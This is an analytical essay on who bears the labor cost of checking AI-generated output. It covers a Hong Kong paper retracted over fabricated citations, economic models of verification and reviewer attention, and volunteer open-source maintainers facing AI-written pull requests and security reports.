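# Who bears the labor cost of verifying AI outputs

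## What verifying an AI output involves, and who is asked to do it

Verifying an AI output means checking whether it is correct and fit for its purpose. AI systems can now produce essays, code, research papers and bug reports in minutes, but anyone who wants to rely on this output still has to check it. *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping* (Sethi, 2026) gives the example of a short story, which a language model can write in a few minutes but a person needs hours to read and evaluate. Much of this checking falls on people who are not paid for it, such as academics who review papers for journals and programmers who maintain free software.

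### One fabricated reference

*Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong*, an article by Bai et al. on the city's falling birth rate, appeared in the journal *China Population and Development Studies* in October 2025. It twice cites a 2017 paper on delayed marriage by F. Chen and P. S. F. Yip, and its reference list gives the volume, issue and page numbers in the *Journal of Family Issues*. The paper does not exist, though the journal does. The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* names it among up to 24 sources in Bai et al. that nobody could verify. Paul Yip, the population researcher credited in the reference, is also a co-author of the article that cites it.

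The entry almost certainly began with a chatbot. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reported that a University of Hong Kong inquiry found AI had generated some of the publications in the list. According to Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025), some academic search tools retrieve records from a fixed catalogue and so almost never invent one. Tay explains elsewhere that general-purpose chatbots tend to compose a plausible reference from patterns in their training data. The results look right because their parts are real. A study of another phantom paper, summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, found that such references recombine genuine authors, journals, dates and keywords. The company behind the chatbot could have made it search a catalogue first,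 and newer models that search the web make fewer of these errors. But a company probably loses little when one customer's bibliography contains a false entry.

The article's lead author, a doctoral student, could have caught it next. Thomson, in *who should be checking for AI generated references?*, allows three minutes to look up a reference. At that rate, the student could have checked the Chen and Yip entry in three minutes and all 61 references in about three hours. The student had good reason to check, since a false reference could damage a career that had barely begun. Yip told reporters that the student had used AI for the references and had not verified them, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). In a survey of researchers reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 41.5% of the 94 who gave valid answers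 admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

For Yip the same check would have taken seconds, because he knows what he has written. He was also the corresponding author, responsible for oversight, and had a reputation to protect. Yet he said he learned of the problem from the student, after seeing the allegations online. The other four authors had given advice and helped with data analysis.

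The journal put the article through two rounds of review. A reviewer who did not know Yip's publications would have needed the full three minutes to check this entry and had little to gain from doing so. Of the 30 reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so actual practice may be worse. The reviewers of this article may not have seen the entry at all. The journal accepted the article on 11 September 2025, and several items in the published list carry a retrieval date of 20 September, so someone was still editing the references after the review had ended.

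Editors sometimes recognize fake citations at a glance. Robert Davison, who edits the *Information Systems Journal*, told the *South China Morning Post*, in a report carried by The Star, that he spots them because he knows the authors in his field, and that some of the fakes name him. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes the same experience at another journal, where a submitted manuscript cited a paper that Williamson never wrote. Spotting a fake this way takes almost no work, but the fake has to reach the right person, and that may happen too late. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned of a garbled reference to his own work from an automatic alert, after a dental journal had published it.

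In Hong Kong, readers discovered the problem. A social media user passed on a friend's remark that many of the references looked like AI inventions, and journalists then searched for them on Google Scholar. The journal at first acknowledged only "mismatches and inaccuracies" and maintained that the article's conclusions stood. In December it retracted the article, and Yip stepped down as associate dean. None of these readers had a duty to check the references, and neither did a librarian whose case Retraction Watch, a site that follows withdrawn papers, described in 2026. After a colleague could not find two references from a medical article, the librarian checked the list and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist.

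Scholars have long taken one another's references on trust. Years before ChatGPT, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a non-existent article that other authors had cited nearly 400 times. Chatbots make it much easier to pass on a false reference by accident.

### What counts as verification

Looking up references is a small part of verifying a paper. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) breaks the job into steps. The checker identifies the main claims, finds the evidence for each, works out the stated and unstated assumptions, tests whether the evidence supports the claims, judges whether the methods suit the question, and keeps track of limitations and contradictions. The verification cost of an output is the time, expertise and delay this takes, whether or not anyone is paid for it. Each new checker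 repeats this work. An author works out the structure of an argument once, but every reviewer and careful reader has to reconstruct it from the prose.

Triage is a quick first sort of submissions into those that need a full check and those that do not. Xu and colleagues used software for this step when they looked for false references in published computer science papers. The program compared 2.2 million references with several databases and flagged 2,530 that it could not match. This removed nearly all of the work, but sixteen people still spent about a month checking the flagged entries by hand. They judged 739 of them invalid, so most of that time went to false alarms.

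AI slop is low-quality AI-generated material that looks plausible enough to need checking. An editor can discard gibberish in seconds, but a well-formatted paper with a false result may get through triage and take up hours of an expert's time.

Three other activities are easy to confuse with verification. Moderation enforces a community's rules, such as those against abuse or advertising, and a post can be false without breaking any of them. Moderation and verification overlap on sites whose rules require accuracy. AI detection tries to establish who or what wrote a text, not whether the text is correct. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers. It probably came from the "cite" button of a conference website, and a detector of AI prose would not have caught it. Testing a model before release measures its average error rate. A developer may learn that its model invents one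 reference in fifty, but a user still has to check the references they receive to find any that are invented.

### Who can end up with the work

The user who prompted the AI system can check its output before passing it on. If the user doesn't, the work may fall to the recipient, such as a colleague or client, or to a gatekeeper, who decides whether a submission enters a shared resource. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the gatekeepers are maintainers. They accept or reject pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Some projects also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and someone has to establish whether each reported flaw is real. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers, usually unpaid, to assess a manuscript before the editors decide on it. Any errors the gatekeepers miss are left for the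 end reader to catch.

Employers and AI companies can bear the cost too, though less visibly. Thomson quotes an estimate by Graham Kendall, who studies academic publishing, that peer review costs British universities about £27.65 million a year in salaries. This assumes that half of the country's roughly 247,000 academics each review five papers a year, at two hours a paper. At the same rates, one extra hour per paper for looking up references would add almost £14 million. When academics review in the evening rather than during working hours, they, not their universities, bear the cost. An AI company would take on some of it if it built checks into its product or compensated people for errors.

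Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing a cost, as opposed to who is formally responsible for it. The term comes from the study of taxes, where the law may require a shop to hand over the sales tax while its customers pay it through higher prices. Citations show a similar split between formal responsibility and the work of checking. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 91.5% of respondents put the primary responsibility for accurate citations on authors, 3.2% on reviewers, and 2.1% each on publishers and on the makers of AI tools. Publishers' rules also assign responsibility to authors. Wiley, for example, holds them responsible for the accuracy of whatever an AI tool gives them. But Davison points out that enforcement depends on editors, who have to verify the reference lists. Such a rule penalizes the author only after somebody else has caught the error, and catching it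 takes most of the work. In Hong Kong the penalties fell on the authors, but readers, reporters and university investigators had done the checking.

Thomson would move the work to publishers, who profit from the journals and whose offices could screen references before any reviewer sees the manuscript. Thomson also says publishers have a commercial incentive to do this, though in the Hong Kong case it was evidently too weak to get the references checked before publication.

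### The cost of each valid item

Gatekeepers want valid submissions, and they have to check the others to find them. Suppose that one check takes *t* hours and that a share *p* of submissions is valid. Checking *N* submissions then takes *Nt* hours and yields *Np* valid ones, so each valid item costs

*Nt* / *Np* = *t* / *p* hours.

Suppose checking a submission takes two hours. If half of submissions are valid, finding each valid one takes an average of 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4 hours, including two spent on bad submissions. If only one in ten is valid, the average rises to 2 ÷ 1/10 = 20 hours, including 18 spent on bad submissions, even though each check still takes two hours. A maintainer with 40 hours a month to spare would then find two valid submissions instead of ten. If AI tools instead helped people submit better work, so that four in five submissions were valid, the average would fall to two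 and a half hours.

This simple version assumes that a bad submission takes as long to check as a good one. Triage can relax that assumption. Let a quick look take *s* hours, let it pass every valid submission, and let it wrongly pass a share *f* of the invalid ones. Each valid item then costs

*s*/*p* + *t*(1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*) hours.

If one submission in ten is valid, a six-minute look at each that lets through one in nine bad submissions cuts the review time per valid submission from 20 hours to 5. If the bad submissions become more convincing and two thirds of them get through, the time rises to 15 hours. AI slop can therefore increase review time both by lowering the share of valid submissions and by making the quick look less useful.

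### Which outputs are easy to check

The time *t* depends heavily on the kind of output. Mathematical proofs in a formal language are the easiest to verify, because a computer can check every step and people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant. Code with tests is the next easiest. A computer can run the tests in seconds, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and a maintainer must also decide whether the project wants the change. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph argues that catching bugs is not part of a human reviewer's job, and that automated tools should do it while people use reviews to share knowledge.

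Looking up a citation takes minutes, but the result is not always clear. No database is complete, and Xu and colleagues found one reference, cited by several papers, that may be an internal document unavailable to outsiders. Checking that a paper exists is also easier than checking that it supports the sentence citing it, which requires someone to read the paper. Tay notes that the search tools that almost eliminate invented references cannot prevent real papers from being cited for claims they don't support.

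Other claims need an expert to check them. Bai et al. attribute 69% of the fall in Hong Kong's fertility between 1981 and 2021 to declining marriage, and checking that figure means repeating their calculation on the census data. Some of the warning signs in their article take patience and less expertise to find. Two tables give the 2016 fertility rate as 0.88 births per woman, and two others give it as about 1.2. A reader can find this discrepancy by comparing the tables, without any database, and it bears on the findings more directly than the missing Chen and Yip paper does.

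Judgments of importance come last, because no search or test can settle them, though they are not always the slowest to make. Ma observes that a reviewer can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and some knowledge of the field, whereas checking its claims means following the whole argument. But that first opinion depends on what researchers in the field already know and care about, and two competent reviewers can still disagree about the paper's importance after agreeing on every fact in it.

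## Why cheap production passes the cost of checking to others

AI has made papers, bug reports and job applications easier to produce, but it has probably reduced the work of checking them by less. People can gain by submitting such work even when it is bad, and gatekeepers cannot tell good work from bad without spending time on it, so they end up doing the checking that the producers skipped. This is the usual economic explanation of cost shifting, in which a producer gains from an output that someone else checks without being paid by the producer. Economists have supported this explanation mainly with models, whose conclusions depend on their assumptions, and there is a serious objection to each step.

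### More submissions, good and bad

The evidence that AI makes production easier is fairly strong. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) and compared researchers whose abstracts began to show signs of AI-assisted writing with similar researchers whose abstracts did not. The adopters' output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because researchers who were about to write more may have been more likely to adopt the tools. But the data end in June 2024, so they don't cover the more capable models released since then.

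Extra output can be good. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output, up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Many of them had presumably spent a lot of time writing in a second language, which doesn't indicate how good their science was.

Better submissions make a gatekeeper's time more productive, but they still take time to check. The maintainer in the earlier example spends 40 hours a month checking 20 submissions, of which ten are valid. If AI triples the number of submissions to 60 and raises the valid share to three quarters, the checking time per valid submission falls from four hours to two hours and 40 minutes, but checking everything would take 120 hours. A maintainer who stops after 40 hours is still better off, with 15 valid submissions instead of ten. The people who wrote the other 30 valid submissions lose out because nobody reads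 their work.

Some software projects already face this problem. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. He reported in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in high volume, often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. Different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs on the Linux kernel's security mailing list. A second report of a known bug can be correct but useless, and someone has to read it to find that out.

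### The gap between producing and checking

Researchers have done much less to measure the fall in checking costs than the rise in output. Ma asserts that the cost of checking has not fallen comparably, but does not measure the difference. AI clearly speeds up some checks. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) divides a journal's work into technical validation (checking whether a paper meets a stated standard of correctness) and endorsement (judging whether it is original and significant). AI increasingly handles the validation. The paper leaves endorsement to people because someone has to answer for the judgment, without assuming that people judge significance better than AI does.

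This division matters because a valid but unimportant paper passes every technical check and still reaches the reviewers. In Bichler and Gopal's model, the relative value of help with judging significance and help with finding errors depends mainly on the ratio of unimportant papers to flawed ones. A journal that receives four unimportant papers for every flawed one would gain roughly four times as much from help with judging significance. If AI halves the time per check but submissions triple, the total work still rises by half.

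Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the argument to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is

*c_A* = *i* / *K*,

where *i* measures how hard the task is to automate and *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify the result is

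*c_H* = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *w* is the wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is the time until the outcome is known. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it, *c_A*, is lower than the wage. It can afford to verify the result when the cost of verification, *c_H*, is lower than its verification budget *B*, the most it will pay for checking. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the safe industrial zone. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form the runaway risk zone. People keep doing the tasks that are too expensive to automate. These tasks form the artisan zone if verifying the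 results is affordable and the pure tacit zone if it is not.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If AI can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points, and at least 30% of all tasks are in the "runaway risk zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to verify it. More computing power increases the share AI can do but not the share people can verify. The share people can verify may even shrink, because people learn to check work by doing routine tasks, which AI takes over. In the model, experience settles at a level equal to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. A firm that automates its junior jobs therefore has to pay for more practice, or it will later have fewer people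 who can check AI's work.

The gap widens largely because of how Catalini and colleagues model the costs of production and checking. Their basic formula for verification contains no term for AI, so more computing power lowers the cost of production but not the cost of checking. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they do not estimate the gap from data. When they let AI check other AI, they assume that the two systems miss some of the same errors, and they add a large penalty for this without measuring it. They only sketch their extensions on liability and on markets for verification. They also recognize that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify, and that better monitoring can reveal sooner whether an output was right. The model gives good reason to expect that unchecked output will spread if checking lags behind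 production, but whether checking does lag has to be established separately for each kind of work.

### The gain from submitting without checking

Catalini and colleagues describe the use of unverified AI output as "privately rational", meaning that the firm gains from it even when others are harmed. Suppose a check costs $30 and would prevent $500 of harm in one output out of ten, so the expected harm per unchecked output is $50. A firm that has to pay for all of that harm will check, but a firm that pays for only a fifth expects to lose $10 per output. It saves $20 by skipping the check, and other people bear the remaining $40. That $40 is an externality, a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. In the model, the externality grows with the amount of AI work, the share that nobody verifies, and how far the AI departs from what people intended. Firms also have reason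 to check too little because the tools and knowledge that come out of checking benefit their competitors too.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. Suppose a company pays $500 for a valid security report and a careless report has a 2% chance of success. The careless report is then worth $10 on average to its sender. Nobody would spend a day writing a report for $10, but it becomes worth sending once AI can write it in a minute. The sender does not pay for the hour that a maintainer spends rejecting it. There are also rewards besides money. Baltes and colleagues point to the public graphs that count a programmer's contributions, and a researcher may benefit from a long list of publications.

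Many producers do check their work, partly because they have a reputation to lose. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. So producers still do some of the checking. But when each submission takes a minute, a few careless people can send a large share of the total. Overloaded reviewers also make careless submissions more attractive. In a model by Bergstrom and Gross (2026), which Achim summarizes, extra submissions strain reviewers, who then make more mistakes, which encourages people to submit still more.

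### Effort as a costly signal

Before AI, gatekeepers could learn something from a submission without checking it in full, because producing it could be a costly signal. Such a signal shows quality or commitment because it is harder for weak submitters to send than for strong ones. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973. A carefully tailored job application was one example, because a qualified applicant could write one more easily and had more reason to bother.

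Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the loss of this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, a large effect when bids run from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because it reflected the time a worker had spent on the proposal, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had on average taken less effort.

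Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. This is an extreme case, since employers can probably still learn something from real ones. Employers hired the best fifth of workers 19% less often and the worst fifth 14% more often. Total economic benefits fell by only 1%, because employers paid less and workers no longer spent time writing.

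Something similar has happened to scientific writing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. An editor who still takes sophisticated prose as a sign of good research will now often pick the wrong papers. Reading more closely may not be enough either. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which AI agents founded their own journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that no reliable method can tell AI-generated text from human writing, so reviewers have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated, including those by people who do not use AI.

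Still, gatekeepers can sometimes tell good work from bad without a full check. *The Price of Submission* (2026) cites two studies, one in economics and one in finance, in which language models separated stronger papers from weaker ones. The studies disagreed on whether the authors' names and affiliations influenced the models. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) recommends a quick, imperfect screen of this kind so that scarce experts check only the most promising items.

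*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a job market in which AI helps weaker applicants more than stronger ones, so the stronger ones have to produce more to stand out. Employers may still be able to tell the two groups apart, but the extra work can outweigh what AI saves. Under other conditions, both groups submit the same thing, and employers learn nothing from it.

Gatekeepers can rely on reputation when effort becomes less informative. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the site introduced its writing tool. Employers relied more on work histories. Yet Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' observable characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. If that is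 right, employers have replaced a good signal of ability with a poor one, and newcomers lose most because they have no work history to show.

### Ignoring, checking or trusting

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models what happens when readers use reputation to decide which papers to check. Each author has a reputation *ρ*, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader gains *V* from using a correct paper and loses *D* from using an incorrect one. The reader's expected payoff is zero from ignoring a paper, *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D* from trusting it unchecked, and *ρV* − *c_v* from verifying it at cost *c_v* and using it only if it is correct.

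Comparing these payoffs gives Kuhle's Proposition 1, a rule for when readers ignore, verify or trust an author. Verifying is at least as good as ignoring when *ρ* is at least *c_v*/*V*. It is better than trusting when the expected damage from an error, (1 − *ρ*)*D*, exceeds the cost of the check, which happens when *ρ* is below 1 − *c_v*/*D*. So readers ignore authors below the lower cutoff, trust those above the upper one, and verify those in between. Suppose *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c_v* = 0.35. For an author with a reputation of 0.6, verifying yields 0.25 and trusting yields −0.2, so the reader verifies. At a reputation of 0.9, verifying yields 0.55 and trusting yields 0.7, so the reader trusts the author without checking. Readers verify nothing if a check costs *VD*/(*V* + *D*) or more, which is two thirds in this example.

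How much readers give up by checking a paper depends on how many other papers compete for their attention. Readers have total attention *A*, and each check uses *κ* of it. Authors gain *b*₀ from every paper, even one that nobody reads, and a further *b* if readers use it. Writing *n* papers takes effort *c_w* *n*²/2, so an author writes (*b*₀ + *bu*)/*c_w* papers, where *u* is the probability that readers use a given paper. This probability is 0 if readers ignore the author, 1 if they trust the author, and *ρ* if they verify, because they then use only the correct papers. Halving *c_w* doubles output if readers behave as before.

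Proposition 2 states that there is exactly one equilibrium. If writing is expensive enough, readers have attention to spare and verify everything. Otherwise *c_v* rises until the papers worth verifying use up exactly the available attention:

(*κ*/*c_w*) × ∫ (*b*₀ + *bρ*) *f*(*ρ*) d*ρ* = *A*,

where *f* describes how reputations are distributed and the integral runs from *c_v*/*V* to 1 − *c_v*/*D*. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2, *b*₀ = *b* = 1, evenly spread reputations, *A* = 0.75 and *κ* = 1, this becomes

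1.5 − 2*c_v* − 0.375*c_v*² = 0.75*c_w*.

At a writing cost of 2 or more, readers verify every paper. The table shows what happens as writing gets cheaper.

| Writing cost | Reputations that readers check | Number of papers | Ignored | Checked | Trusted | Errors among trusted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 0.75 | 0% | 100% | 0% | none |
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.82 | 1.45 | 24% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
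| 0.5 | 0.51 to 0.74 | 2.80 | 37% | 27% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 13.48 | 47% | 6% | 47% | 16% |

Readers check the same number of papers, 0.75, in every row. Once they have used all their attention, a lower writing cost doesn't add to their work, but it does harm other people. Authors with low reputations lose their readers, even though about a third of the ignored papers in the last row are correct, and people who rely on trusted papers run into more errors. When the writing cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the number of papers rises about ninefold, while the number of wrong papers in use rises about 33-fold. As the writing cost approaches zero, the two cutoffs meet at *D*/(*V* + *D*), or two thirds, and the share of papers that readers verify falls to zero.

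This reverses if the attention per check falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing (Proposition 3). Readers then check a wider range of authors, because the cutoffs depend only on *A* × *c_w*/*κ*. Suppose both the attention per check and the cost of writing start at 1. If both halve, the range stays the same. If the cost of writing halves and the attention per check falls to a quarter, readers verify every paper again. AI referees might reduce the attention per check that much, though Kuhle shows that they can introduce errors of their own. Doubling the number of human reviewers would have the same effect on the cutoffs as halving the attention per check.

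The model also applies to journals, if ignoring a paper means rejecting it without review and trusting it means accepting it on the author's reputation. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees judged the same paper under different names. Only 23% of referees wanted to reject the paper when the sole name on it was a Nobel laureate's. The share rose to 48% when the paper carried no name, and to 65% when it carried just the name of a junior co-author. Referees do seem to use reputation, but they know it far less precisely than the readers in Kuhle's model do. The model also assumes that an author's reputation stays the same however many papers the author writes. A respected scientist who used AI to write ten times as many papers would probably make more mistakes, and readers would eventually notice.

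### When reviewers withdraw

Kuhle treats the supply of attention as fixed, while Achim lets reviewers decide how much time to give and finds that they may give less when work becomes easier to produce. In Achim's model, an editor sees the scope of a submission (how ambitious and elaborate it is) but not how good the researcher is, and decides how deeply to review submissions of each scope. Authors want a deep review because a result that survives one is worth more.

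An editor can reserve a certain kind of review for strong researchers by requiring larger submissions, but only while the extra effort of producing one exceeds what a weak researcher would gain from that review. Suppose the gain is 5 and the extra effort is 8. Imitating strong researchers isn't worthwhile, but it becomes so if AI cuts the extra effort to 2. The editor can demand even larger submissions until the extra effort again exceeds 5, but reviewers then have more to read. Achim's Theorem 1 shows that preserving the same difference in rewards would eventually take more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

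The editor can also make imitation less attractive by giving strong work less scrutiny and weak work more. The best available policy does some of this, so reviewers spend too little time on strong work, where checking would establish the most knowledge, and too much on weak work. Theorem 2 shows that, once production is cheap enough, the knowledge that a fixed amount of reviewer time can verify stays flat or falls. Theorem 3 adds that strong and weak work become equally likely to pass verification if the value of a successful check scales with the researcher's quality. The editor may then treat the two groups the same, though Theorem 4 shows that the editor still treats them differently where doing so saves reviewer time.

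Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to contribute to science. When an hour of reviewing contributes less, they offer fewer hours, which reduces verified knowledge further. By Theorem 5, both reviewing hours and verified knowledge eventually stop rising and may fall, and Theorem 6 gives conditions under which they keep falling. If the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, and 10% more reviewing would verify about 5% more knowledge, the reduction in hours makes the loss of verified knowledge about a third larger.

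The result reverses if the editor can see how good the researchers are. Reviewing time and verified knowledge then stay the same or increase when research takes fewer resources to produce. The problem in this model therefore arises because the editor can't see researchers' quality, and it would arise even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Better early information about submissions, faster checking, or a fee that rises with scope would ease it. Even if verified knowledge declines, society could gain overall because producing research uses fewer resources.

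Two of Achim's assumptions limit how far the result applies. The first is that AI makes papers easier to produce but not to review, which rules out the most obvious remedy, making review easier. The second is that every author welcomes scrutiny, which is truer of an ambitious scientist than of someone who hopes a fabricated paper will get past reviewers.

The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is weaker than the drop in acceptance rates suggests. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over that period, so reviewers as a group did roughly the same number of reviews and turned down most of the additional requests. The decline is also measured from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

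### Is reviewer time a commons?

Baltes and colleagues describe the problem as a tragedy of the commons, an idea the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 with the example of a shared pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of adding another animal, but everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin it. In software, each contributor gets the credit for another pull request, while the whole project loses the time it takes to review. One team in the online discussions that Baltes and colleagues studied received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. The researchers chose discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so the discussions show what overloaded teams experience but not how common such overload is.

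Economists usually define a commons as a resource where one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Reviewer time clearly meets the first condition, since a maintainer cannot spend the same hour on two reports. The second is doubtful, because reviewers can say no. In Duck of Minerva's *Is Peer Review Broken?* (2026), a scholar reports receiving 79 review requests in 2025 and completing just over 30. Herders who share a pasture cannot turn away each other's cattle so easily. Inside a company the comparison is weaker still, because the employer pays both the person who writes the code and the person who reviews it, and can tell the writer to slow down.

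The comparison works better for the open channel through which submissions arrive. Anyone can send a report to a project that accepts them from the public, and someone has to look at it before deciding to ignore it. A maintainer who discards security reports unread may miss a real flaw. When a scholar declines a review, the editor has to find someone else, and the author waits. Reviewers' goodwill can also run out. An unused hour cannot be saved for later, but a volunteer who has wasted too many hours may stop volunteering.

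Projects can close or narrow the channel. The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, and GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open. Hardin's story leaves out such rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Baltes and colleagues draw on, documented communities that kept shared resources in good condition by setting and enforcing their own rules. Gatekeepers can therefore reduce the risk that the commons is ruined, although restrictions on outsiders also keep out some newcomers with good work.

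*Flow-by-Flow* describes overloaded reviewers who, instead of openly refusing submissions, keep approving them with little or no examination or judge them by the applicant's affiliation. The institution appears to function normally, but the work of checking falls to whoever relies on what it approves. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that the three to five experts reviewing each of those papers had missed, which left the work of finding them to others.

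## Volunteer maintainers who check code and security reports

Volunteers maintain the "vast majority" of open-source software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, which gives no figure. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once.

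Some maintainers do earn a living from the work. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, has worked on it full time since 2019, funded by companies that buy support contracts. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes working 50-hour weeks, late into the evening, and says that nobody counts the hours.

### What a reviewer has to find out

Even when a pull request passes the automated tests, the maintainer has to work out what the change is for, whether it suits the project's design, whether anyone has tested the new behavior, and who will repair the code if it fails in two years.

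*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines reviewability as how well a pull request equips reviewers to evaluate it. A reviewable pull request gives them enough context and evidence, keeps to a limited scope, and has a person behind it who will answer questions. A change can be correct but hard to review because nobody has explained it. A contributor can also make unfinished work easy to review by saying what it is meant to do and where the doubts are. The paper calls missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to make up for them.

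A change can be correct and still not be worth a maintainer's time. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes three pull requests from a stranger that fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. Anthropic's model Claude had made the corrections, and all of them were right. Neil closed the three pull requests without comment, suspecting that the sender wanted to improve their public profile and had no interest in the project.

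Jonathan Corbet maintains the documentation of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A newcomer sent a large set of machine-generated patches documenting the kernel's memory management. Reviewers asked pointed questions, but more than a week after the patches arrived, they had received no reply. Corbet remarks that, in the past, someone who had written that many pages would at least have tried to defend them. If the maintainers had accepted the patches, they would have become responsible for correcting and updating pages that the sender had abandoned.

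Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written largely by AI. As a group, they did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, reasons specific to the project, evidence beyond a passing automated test, a responsive contributor, and a named person to maintain the code later. Most (77.8%) said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

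These are recollections from people the researchers sought out because they had reviewed AI-written code, so the sample can't show how common the experience is. The researchers collected 3,873 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, so most of the people they could have reached did not answer, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. That suggests a moderate rise in the work per pull request, although a round can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon.

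Reviewers may also be getting less in return. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) examines blogs, Reddit threads and a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers to open source. (A DDoS attack disables a server by flooding it with requests.) One mentor had enjoyed reviewing beginners' flawed pull requests because the mistakes came from a genuine effort to learn, but now felt like an unpaid checker of a robot's code. Another said that a patch used to reveal what its author had misunderstood, and that AI now hides this. Reviewing a beginner's useless code can still be worthwhile if the beginner goes on to become a colleague, but the volunteer's time is probably wasted if the beginner only passes the comments on to a chatbot.

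### Counting the bad pull requests

Afroz and colleagues then looked for the flood in the records of 294 popular GitHub projects, collecting about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues (bug reports and requests) from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, extended it through 2025 to estimate what would have happened if nothing had changed, and compared this estimate with the actual 2025 figures.

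The difference was largest for people who contributed to a project only once. Maintainers merged their pull requests at a rate 18.18% below the counterfactual, a drop of about nine percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to 40%.

The number of pull requests was 6.8% above the counterfactual, a smaller rise than the word "flood" suggests. That is about 520 extra a week across all 294 projects, or fewer than two per project. Repeat contributors sent about 497 of these and one-time contributors only about 25. The data-visualization tool Kibana went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the total excess. Kibana is developed by a company, Elastic, so paid staff probably did much of the extra reviewing there. The average can still hide a few small projects that were overwhelmed.

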